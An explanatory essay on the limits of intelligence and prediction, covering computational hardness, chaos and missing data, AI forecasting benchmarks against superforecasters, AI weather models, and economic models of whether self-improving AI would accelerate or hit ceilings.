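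Whether P equals NP matters for the limits of intelligence because learning is a kind of search. In a 2009 passage that cplxphil quoted in *Fortnow's paper regarding the status of the P vs. NP problem* (2009), Fortnow wrote that if P equals NP, learning becomes easy, since a computer can find the smallest program that fits the data. That would be close to a practical version of AIXI's method. Vision and translation would become trivial, and forecasts of weather and earthquakes would be much better. But "easy" might still mean *n*^100 steps, which is too many to run for any useful *n*.

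Since 2009 computers have become very good at vision and translation without anyone showing that P equals NP. The programs only had to work well and didn't have to be the smallest ones that fit the data.

### Hard problems with good answers

Chess has roughly 10^44 legal positions, and nobody knows whether White can force a win from the start. Mathematicians have proved that perfect play takes exponential time in a version of chess played on boards of any size. Yet a program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion, because it only has to find better moves than its opponent in the positions that come up, not the best move in every position.

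Many problems that are hard in the worst case can often be solved in practice. According to MIT course notes, programs often solve SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, very efficiently in practice, although they fail on some real cases. Every known method for finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities takes exponential time in the worst case, but in 2006 researchers proved that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points. Real problems usually contain patterns that a program can exploit, and a delivery company would be content with a route 1% longer than the shortest.

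Settling for a good answer instead of the best one doesn't always make a problem easier. If every condition in a 3-SAT puzzle has three different variables, choosing values by coin toss satisfies seven conditions in eight on average, because a condition fails only when all three tosses come out wrong. Johan Håstad proved that if P and NP differ, no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share, even for puzzles where some choice satisfies every condition. This limit applies to guarantees that cover every puzzle, so a program may still do much better on the puzzles people want to solve.

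Cryptographers, by contrast, need every key to be hard to find, because a cipher is useless if only its worst cases are hard. Physical limits on computation help. A perfect machine that erased only one bit per guess, running on all of Colossus 2's power, would take about 33 years to try every 128-bit key and about 10^40 years to try every 256-bit key. Reversible or quantum computers could change these figures, and a shortcut through the cipher would make them irrelevant. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use have no shortcut.

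A proof that P and NP differ would not establish a practical limit on AI. It would show that some problems become very hard as they grow, but every 256-bit cipher in use might still be easy to break. To set a practical limit, a theorem would have to apply to problems of the sizes people care about, and to typical cases as well as the worst ones. It would also have to rule out approximate answers that are good enough to use, and hold for every machine that physics allows.

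Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that some ciphers can't be broken, even with unlimited computing power. Suppose a sender flips or keeps each bit of a message according to a fresh coin toss, and shares the results of the tosses only with the receiver. Someone who intercepts the encrypted message learns only its length, because every message of that length would be equally likely to produce it. Even a superintelligence could do no better than guess, since the encrypted text doesn't contain the evidence it would need.

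## How far better reasoning can improve prediction

Shannon's cipher is an extreme case of a common problem, in which thinking harder doesn't help because the evidence doesn't contain the answer. Chess is the opposite, because everything a player needs is on the board. Forecasts of elections, wars and storms fall in between. Sceptics think skilled people have already eliminated most of the avoidable error, while others think much of what remains comes from ignorance and could still be reduced. This part of the dispute is the easiest to test, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events.

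### Irreducible error

Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the *Brier score*. It is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If an event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the score will on average be

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

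The first term is *irreducible error*, the prediction error that remains even with perfect reasoning about the available data. The second is the forecaster's mistake, which better reasoning can remove. Suppose a football team has a 70% chance of winning each match. A forecaster who says 60% scores 0.22 on average, and a perfect reasoner who says 70% scores 0.21. Perfect reasoning therefore reduces the error by only 0.01, and the remaining 0.21 is irreducible.

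More data can change this. Suppose the team wins 90% of its matches when its best striker is fit and 50% when he is injured, and he is fit half the time. A forecaster who checks the injury list will score 0.17 on average. Error that one forecaster cannot reduce may therefore be reducible for another who has more information. Yet the forecaster who gives the team a 70% chance in every match is also well calibrated, because it does win 70% of them overall. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that a forecast can't be improved.

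### Chaos

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of everything in the universe and every force acting on it, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson reply in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that even a superintelligence would have to start from approximate measurements. In a chaotic system, small errors in those measurements grow exponentially.

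Suppose errors double every day and a forecast becomes useless once its error is 32 times what it was at the start. The forecast is then good for five days. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so instruments a thousand times as precise would add only about ten days, and instruments a million times as precise about 20. In general, the useful life of the forecast, counted in doublings, is

log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

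Better theories and faster computers don't overcome this, because the information is missing from the starting measurements. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle also rules out perfect measurement of particles. Heninger and Johnson note that in some systems, uncertainty on the scale of atoms can make visible motion unpredictable surprisingly soon.

Some features of a chaotic system, such as its averages, can still be predictable. Nobody can say in January whether it will rain in Paris on 14 June, but anyone can say that June will be warmer. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find patterns in chaos that people have missed. In the worst systems, however, even the averages drift unpredictably. They also admit that chaos is much easier to prove in simple systems than in messy ones such as brains, so their argument shows that prediction is tightly limited in some systems but not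 how many human affairs are limited in this way.

### Data that nobody collected

Some evidence is missing because nobody recorded it, or because nobody could. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, use election polls as an example. In May 2024, 54.4% of the people who answered a set of American poll questions supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of those approached had answered. If a share *r* responds and a share *s* of them supports a candidate, support in the whole population can be anywhere from

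*rs* to *rs* + (1 − *r*)

For Trump, the range was 0.7% to 99.4%. Polling ten times as many people at the same response rate would not narrow it.

Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that people who don't respond resemble those of similar background who do. If they assume only that support in the two groups differs by at most five percentage points, they get a range, which puts Trump's support between about 49.5% and 59.3%. But nothing in the poll shows that five points is the right limit. To find out, pollsters need other data, such as follow-up interviews with people who ignored the first call.

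The same problem affects any question about what would have happened otherwise. A patient who recovered on one drug might have recovered faster on another, but no doctor can observe the same illness treated both ways. Randomised trials help by making the groups of patients comparable, though some patients drop out or don't take their assigned drug, which can weaken the comparison.

Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current types of AI will handle missing data better than people do. They find that machine learning usually relies on the same convenient assumption that pollsters make. This is a criticism of current practice more than evidence of a limit on intelligence, and they allow that some future AI might find a better approach. Choosing credible assumptions is also a skill, one they consider a large part of intelligence. For example, researchers have compared more than 4,000 old polls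 with the election results, and a better reasoner might learn more from such records about how far off polls tend to be. It would still have to assume that the next election will resemble past ones.

### AI against superforecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor took the sceptical view in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple software. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They conceded that the forecasting prediction was not quite precise, because they hadn't decided how much to allow for small human failings such as poor calibration.

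The benchmark for human prediction is *superforecasters*, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Skill can therefore remove a lot of error from forecasts of world events.

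The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Half the questions come from data series, such as share prices and counts of armed clashes, and the rest come from forecasting websites and prediction markets. The human results date from July 2024. The AI systems have answered newer questions, so the Institute adjusts the scores for difficulty.

On these adjusted Brier scores, the best language models improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in the year to October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters were 0.017 points ahead, about a year of progress at that rate, and projected that models would match them in November 2026.

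It happened sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading one, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, there would be a 41% chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The Institute also warns that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age.

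Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that AI systems were being compared with predictions superforecasters had made two years earlier, in 2024. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although experiments show that teams do better. Some of the questions also have little to do with geopolitics, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Some systems may also be copying market prices. When OpenAI's older model GPT-4.5 was shown these prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

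These criticisms of the test are fair, even though the company making them has an interest in the result. Its evidence that people are still ahead is weaker. It reports that in September 2025 superforecasters put the probability of a cut in American interest rates at 100%, while the market's estimate hovered in the low 90s and an AI system's dipped below 90%. The cut happened, but on a single question a correct forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.0064 Brier points, and a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets the worst possible score.

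Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the copying problem using more than 420,000 forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions. Entrants see a price from ten days before the deadline. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for luck among so many competitors. On the test's index, where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight 100, the August results were as follows:

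| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who just repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, so the index measures how much each competitor improves on them. The two leaders improve on them by about the same amount. The human score is based on only 57 questions, so Cassi's one-point lead means very little.

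One older result suggests that market prices contain error that reasoning can remove. On questions from busy prediction markets, the system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) did worse than the market, but an average of the two did better than the market alone. If all of the market's error had been irreducible, averaging in the system's forecasts could not have reduced it.

AI has done better in later results. In February, the forecasting website Metaculus (2026) expected AI to overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. People took the first two places in its spring tournament, the Metaculus Cup, but on 5 September AI systems came first, second and fifth in the summer cup, which had hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The Hindustan Times points out that the human entrants were not necessarily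 the world's best forecasters and the questions covered only four months.

Some AI forecasters have also made money. A developer of one, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, attributes much of this success to speed, since a program can check hundreds of markets a week for mistaken prices. The developer told Alexander that he couldn't do it again because his program had already made the easy profits.

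Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because nobody has shown AI clearly beating a well-equipped team of superforecasters at predicting geopolitical events. But it seems less likely to keep holding than it did in 2025.

### Why parity doesn't settle the question

A machine that improves steadily from below must pass the human level whether or not people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will level off at or a little above the human level, but if they are wrong, it will keep improving. Alexander therefore considers their prediction a great test case. In July 2026, he expected good evidence within a year and a decisive answer within two.

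Daniel Reeves has argued that the gains in prediction from better reasoning level off. He and his colleagues found in 2010 that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports results and 6% for cinema takings. If crowds with money at stake can hardly improve on a simple formula, perhaps there is little left to discover that would make the predictions better.

Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten) that leagues deliberately make sport hard to predict. They use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, since few people would watch a contest with a known winner. In the sports study, the best forecasts beat always guessing 50% by 0.04 Brier points. On Metaculus, where most questions concern geopolitics, professionals beat it by 0.13, which leaves them with an average score of about 0.12. A perfect score is 0, so better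 forecasting could lower theirs by at most that amount. How much of the 0.12 is due to chance is unknown.

He puts the probability that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%. On a scale where professionals score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100, two of his rough methods suggest that AI might level off at 56 or 65. Both assume that AI will improve on people by as much as some earlier advance in forecasting improved on its predecessor, so they are illustrations more than estimates.

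The systems' failures also suggest that some error is removable. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, notes that AI agents still can't read some web pages that people can. Such faults reduce accuracy and should be easy to fix. The same forecaster finds that AI can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Human forecasters seldom have time for that, so some of their error probably comes from not reading such documents.

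Forecasts about AI have been poor. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, by the end of the year. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came out that November. One such miss could be chance, but top forecasters have underestimated AI year after year, so the error is systematic.

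Parity also covers only one kind of question. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. Forecasts over decades remain almost untested, because few researchers want to wait that long for the results. Many governments and companies need both conditional and long-range forecasts.

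### The weather

Meteorologists have long put the limit of detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. Their reason is worse than ordinary chaos. In 1969 Edward Lorenz showed, in a simplified model of turbulence, that the smallest errors can spread to larger scales so quickly that shrinking them eventually stops helping. Researchers often call this the *butterfly effect*. Suppose that halving the starting error once gains a day, and that each further halving gains half as much time as the one before:

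| Starting error | Days gained in ordinary chaos | Days gained with a butterfly effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1/8 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | Just under 2 |

In the middle column, patience and money always buy more time. In the last, no instrument will ever gain more than two days.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI model trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015, to forecast the weather of 2020. After each forecast, they compared it with the actual weather, calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, and reran the forecast with those changes, up to 100 times at each stage. Over 732 forecasts, this cut the average squared error at ten days by 86%, so the typical error fell by a little over 60%. In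 a smaller set of 61 forecasts, the forecasts retained some skill for 33 days.

Vonich and Hakim already knew the weather they were trying to match, so this was not forecasting in the usual sense. They cannot yet find such starting conditions in advance. When they gave the improved conditions to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Much of the improvement therefore came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. Some of it seems to have come from correcting real errors in the starting conditions, since on average the changes strengthened tropical air circulation, which other evidence suggests the original records understate.

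Selz and Craig (2026) give a reason for doubt in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*. They ran six AI models and a conventional physics-based one from starting conditions that differed by only a thousandth of the uncertainty in present-day measurements. In the most detailed version of the physics model, the differences, measured as energy, grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly around rain and storms. They then spread and doubled about once a day. None of the AI models reproduced this pattern consistently. Some showed no rapid growth at all, which would imply that there is no limit to how far ahead weather can be forecast. In others, including GraphCast, rounding errors on the computer's chips accounted for most of the rapid growth.

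Selz and Craig think the cause is the training data. Weather records are estimates, with errors about a thousand times as large as the disturbances in the experiment, so no model could learn the effects of such small disturbances from them. In coarser versions of the physics model, predictability ran out after 12 to 13 days, and better measurements improved forecasts less and less once starting errors fell below about a tenth of today's.

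If GraphCast lacks a real butterfly effect, its weather may be easier to steer than the actual atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim answer that their forecasts matched the real weather for weeks, which they think would hardly be possible if small disturbances scrambled the large patterns within two weeks. But fitting in hindsight can mislead. A computer generates "random" coin tosses from a starting number, and someone who has seen ten results can try starting numbers until one reproduces them, but that wouldn't mean anyone could have predicted the tosses. Vonich and Hakim's fit is more impressive than this, because they could adjust only about 1.6% as many values as they had to match. Neighbouring weather readings are so alike, though, that the percentage makes the match look harder than it was. Only forecasts made before the event can settle whether real weather is predictable that far ahead.

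Even if the older view is right, weather forecasts can still improve. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate that cutting today's errors in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. A superintelligence could probably reach that range with better instruments and better use of their readings. Whether it could ever forecast a month ahead depends on how fast small errors grow in the atmosphere.

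### Measuring, experimenting and controlling

If an agent can act, it can collect more data, run experiments, or steer events so that it no longer needs a long-range forecast.

New measurements help most when the missing facts are easy to get, like the striker's injury, and least in chaotic systems, where each extra day of prediction requires measurements that are more precise by a constant factor. Experiments address the problem that Dominitz and Manski describe by producing outcomes that nobody would otherwise have seen. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study cause and effect in this way. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on as often as they like, which they can't do with a real country. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect social costs to put hard limits on experiments with people and organisations, from drug tests to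 economic policy, and they think societies would be right to impose them.

It can be possible to control a system without being able to predict it far ahead. Suppose a machine drifts off course and its error doubles every minute. A forecast of its position that starts out wrong by one millimetre will be wrong by more than a kilometre after 20 minutes. But a controller who measures the position to within a millimetre every minute and corrects it will keep the machine within about two millimetres of its course, even after a year. Cyclists stay upright in much the same way, although they can't predict which way they will be leaning in ten minutes.

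However, a controller needs a way to act on the system, and it has to react faster than the errors grow. A cyclist can correct a wobble with the handlebars, but nobody has the means to push a storm back on course every hour. A superintelligence without access to the relevant machinery could therefore forecast such a system but not control it.

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain could make people hard to manipulate, because even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how someone would respond. That would protect people against a plan that depends on predicting every reply in advance, but less so against a system that reads each reply before choosing its next message, as long as the person keeps answering.

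## Whether self-improving AI would run into a ceiling

In many fields, physics, computation and missing evidence set limits far above what people can do, so AI could improve for a long time before reaching them. How long depends partly on whether people or AI systems do the improving. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that people would need to build only one ultraintelligent machine, because it could design a better one itself. In the passage that Ord quotes, Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion."

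The argument works only if the new machine is also better at designing machines, so that it can build a third, and so on. Even then, it shows only that a better machine can always follow. The improvements might shrink at every step, as they did for the machine that reads medical scans, and add up to very little. An explosion therefore depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

Genewein and colleagues add that, besides redesigning itself, AI can produce proofs, programs and solved problems for its successors to learn from. AlphaZero improved this way, learning from its own games while its basic design stayed the same. A group of AI systems can also divide up its work more efficiently and use the savings to run more systems.

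### The growth equation

Researchers often describe this feedback with a single equation. If *A* is the level of AI, its rate of improvement is

*k* × *A*^*r*

where *k* sets the general pace and *r* is how strongly better AI speeds up its own improvement. If *r* is 0, better AI doesn't speed up research at all, and *A* rises by the same amount every year. If *r* is 1, the rate of improvement rises in proportion to *A*, which gives exponential growth, as with compound interest. If *r* is above 1, doubling *A* more than doubles the rate, and *A* reaches infinity on a particular date. Here is the growth from a level of 1 when *A* at first improves at 10% a year:

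| Year | *r* = 0 | *r* = 1/2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |
| 20 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 7.39 | |

If *r* is below 0, improvement slows down as AI gets better, but *A* still eventually passes every finite level. No value of *r* produces a ceiling, so anyone who uses this equation has already assumed there isn't one and is asking only how fast *A* rises.

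The value of *r* comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In his model, *L* researchers improve a technology at a rate proportional to

*L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

The exponent *λ* is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. *β* is above 0 because people find the easy ideas first. With a fixed number of researchers, *r* is 1 − *β*, so growth is slower than exponential.

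This changes if the researchers are AI programs on a fixed set of computers. Making the programs twice as efficient then doubles the number of researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*, and

*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

Growth speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β*. Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.4. Each time efficiency doubles, the extra researchers raise the percentage growth rate by 41% and the harder ideas lower it by 24%, which leaves it about 7% higher. If *β* is 0.6 instead, the growth rate falls by about 7% with each doubling.

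In this version, *A* measures efficiency, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion, in which the same computers do more and more work of the same quality. He considers this a rough lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

### When growth reaches infinity

In the last column of the table, *A* doubles after 5 years, again after 2.5 more, again after 1.25 more, and so on. All the doublings together take ten years. In general, if the rate of improvement at level *A* is *f*(*A*), the time needed to reach infinity is

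∫ d*A* ÷ *f*(*A*)

from the present level upwards. Growth reaches infinity on a particular date only if this total is finite.

Doublings can keep getting faster without meeting this condition. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time still grows without limit. This is roughly what happens when the rate of improvement is *A* × log *A*. The number of zeros in *A* then doubles at regular intervals, so *A* might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. This growth eventually overtakes any exponential, but *A* is still finite on every date.

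Ord gives an example of how this could happen, in which *A* is the number of automated researchers and each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of *A*. *A* then grows at a rate proportional to *A* × log *A*. But small changes to these assumptions would change the result. If the rate were *A* × (log *A*)², *A* would reach infinity in a finite time, and if ideas got even slightly harder to find, growth could be slower than exponential.

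### The time each round takes

In the equations, improvement is continuous, but AI improves in rounds. Someone has to design, train and test a system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time* and argues that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

If every round takes at least a day, at most about 3,650 rounds fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* is still finite at the end, however large the gains. For *A* to become infinite in a finite time, the rounds must shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time, and their gains must add up without limit. Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Computing speed was doubling about every two years, and he supposed that AI took over the research behind it. Each doubling would make the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long.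 Infinitely many doublings would then take four years in total.

Large gains can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. Adapting an example of Ord's, imagine two systems whose first round takes a year:

| | Tortoise | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Length of round *n*, in years | 1/*n*^1.01 | 1/*n* |
| Effect of round *n* | Adds 1/*n* to *A* | Multiplies *A* by 2^*A* |
| Reaches infinity? | Yes, after about 101 years | Never |

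The hare starts at a level of 1 and rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a 620-digit number in just over two years. The tortoise gains only about 14 in its first million rounds. Anyone living through both would say the hare had exploded, so whether growth reaches infinity is a poor guide to how disruptive it would be. Ord makes a similar point about safety. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

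The time each round of self-improvement takes is unlikely to shrink to zero. According to Ord, AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but designing a better way to train models takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. The quick rounds change so little that they probably soon stop producing gains.

Epoch AI finds that the time leading language models spend in training has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, leading models would reach that length around 2027. If research sped up, developers would have a reason to shorten their runs, since a long run would produce an outdated model.

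### The four phases and the ceilings

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through four phases. At first, people do the research, and AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over the work, rounds of improvement get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, *A* approaches a ceiling and levels off.

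Suppose each round of improvement raises *A* by 20%, and automation shortens a round from a year to a month. *A* would then grow about ninefold a year instead of 20%. Reaching a ceiling a million times the starting level would take a little over six years instead of 76.

The usual equation for the last phase makes the growth rate proportional to

1 − *A* ÷ *K*

where *K* is the ceiling. When *A* is 1% of *K*, growth still has 99% of its full speed, so the early data would hardly show that a ceiling exists. If *A* was growing ninefold a year, it would go from 1% of the ceiling to half of it in about two years.

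Growth stops at the first ceiling that AI can't get past, which may be far below the highest. The table returns to Ord's ceilings, from the top down, and adds possible ways past them, some of which Genewein and colleagues suggest:

| Ceiling | What sets it | Possible way past it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to experiment, and can't predict everything | None |
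| Resources | The matter and energy of one solar system | Expansion to other stars |
| Hardware | The best possible silicon chip | Another kind of computer |
| Algorithms | The best possible neural network | Another method of learning |
| Training data | Skills and facts that the data leave out | Experiments, simulations and practice |
| Early stalling | Some weakness in the AI that starts the process | Help from people |

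Expansion to other stars would be slow even at the speed of light, because the reachable volume grows only with the cube of time. After 1,000 years, doubling that volume would take another 260 years, and after 10,000 years, another 2,600.

Two intelligence explosions that began with different systems could therefore end at different levels, and neither plateau would show where the limit of intelligence is. A plateau might also be temporary, because an AI at the limit of neural networks could still be good enough to help people find a better approach.

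Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would let current methods succeed at work that a computer can't check. Evaluation also gets harder during self-improvement, since people would have to judge better and better systems in less and less time. So AI could become much more efficient while remaining worse than people at some kinds of work.

### When people still do part of the research

Tasks that AI can't yet do could also hold back self-improvement. In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, because it implies that some number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

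Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. The tasks are *complements*, inputs that each limit what the other can add. Faster programming, for example, helps less if nobody has decided which experiment to run. The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, is a number for how easily one input replaces another, and for complements it is below 1. If AI does a share *α* of the tasks, then even with unlimited computing power, research output is at most

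(1 − *α*)^(−1 ÷ (1 − *σ*))

times what the same people could produce alone.

With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −2. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the limit is 0.1^(−2), or 100 times the human-only rate, and if it does 99%, the limit is 10,000 times that rate.

An example shows why the limit is 100 and not 10. Suppose a discovery takes 100 steps, one after another, and each of 100 people does one step in a day. The discovery takes 100 days. Then AI learns to do 90 of the steps instantly, and the people who did them move to the other ten steps. Each of those steps has ten people and takes a tenth of a day, so the discovery takes one day. If AI does 99 steps, all 100 people share the last one and finish it in a hundredth of a day, which is 10,000 times as fast as before.

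The limit depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity | 50% automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.61 | 6 | 370 | 130,000 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 100,000 | 10 billion |

Tadepalli uses 0.61 as a central estimate but considers values from 0 to 0.83. These are limits on research effort, and AI improves less if some of that effort is duplicated. If *λ* is 0.5, for example, 100 times the effort increases the pace only tenfold.

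Automating more tasks raises the limit set by the remaining human tasks, but doesn't supply the labour needed to reach it. If AI learned to do nearly every task but became no more efficient, the same computers would have to spread their work over more tasks. For an explosion to happen on a fixed number of computers, both the efficiency of AI and this limit must therefore more than double each time the total research done so far doubles.

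Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, or 1.07 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research staff. The estimate for the human limit, 3.45 doublings, relies on METR's time horizons and on how long research tasks take people. Each time the horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the remaining work, so if it could do half of all research at first, it can do 80% after one doubling and 92% after two.

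Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for the human limit. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the plausible ranges, and 49% of them led to an explosion. Tadepalli warns that the data are too poor to treat this figure as a probability. Efficiency grows about 9% a year according to one source and more than threefold according to another. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens.

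The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes an explosion look easier than it is. It also assumes that AI never does all of the research, and it counts better-than-human judgment about what to study only as extra efficiency. Both assumptions may make an explosion look harder. Because the model's equations are continuous, every explosion in it reaches infinity, which Ord's minimum generation time would prevent.

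### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that accelerating growth would last long enough to take AI far beyond people. He says the claim that it would is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18.

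Forecasts of this kind of growth have been wrong before. A famous model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at about 11 billion. Ord replies that such a model only needs to fit part of the curve. If it fits while AI becomes 1,000 times as capable, a later plateau won't undo that gain. This is a good defence of the equation, but it doesn't show that AI will become that capable before growth slows.

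Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the research behind each doubling became 18 times as expensive.

Growth models already allow for this through *β*, as Thorstad acknowledges, so the dispute is about the size of *β*. The chip example may even count against him. Over those 43 years, research effort doubled about four times and the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, or about five doublings for each doubling of effort. That is above Tadepalli's threshold of one, so progress would have accelerated if better chips had supplied the researchers for the next chips. Drug research appears to fall far below the threshold. For AI, Tadepalli's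 estimate is so close to the threshold that either side could be right.

Thorstad also points out that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's running time can shrink to nothing but the rest can't shrink at all, the program becomes at most ten times as fast. This is the top row of the table above, where the elasticity is 0. It is a good argument against an infinite speed-up, but not against a tenfold one. Thorstad suggests that familiar algorithms may already be close to the best possible. The new Fourier transform improved on 61 years of work by people, but only about fourfold for a million samples.

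Another objection is that computers have become exponentially more powerful while their results have improved only linearly in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In chess and Go, whether the improvement looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it, as discussed earlier. Weather forecasting is different because chaos limits forecasts. Thorstad is also right to ask what it would mean for a machine to be 1,000 times as intelligent as a person.

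The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines. His evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, can't show that growth would last through many rounds of self-improvement.

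Ord's mathematics supports this objection but also limits what sceptics can claim. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on every future round, so past measurements can neither prove it nor rule it out. For example, AI that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on would never reach infinity, though its first few months might suggest that it would.

### Growth in computing power

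Thorstad expected physical limits to slow the growth of computing power, since the smallest transistors were only about ten times as wide as an atom. Companies have kept total computing power growing partly by buying many more chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than in 2023, when Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

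In November, Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run AI agents, which limits how many automated researchers can work at once, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Demand is rising even faster. OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices customers pay. That pace can't last long, because it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year.

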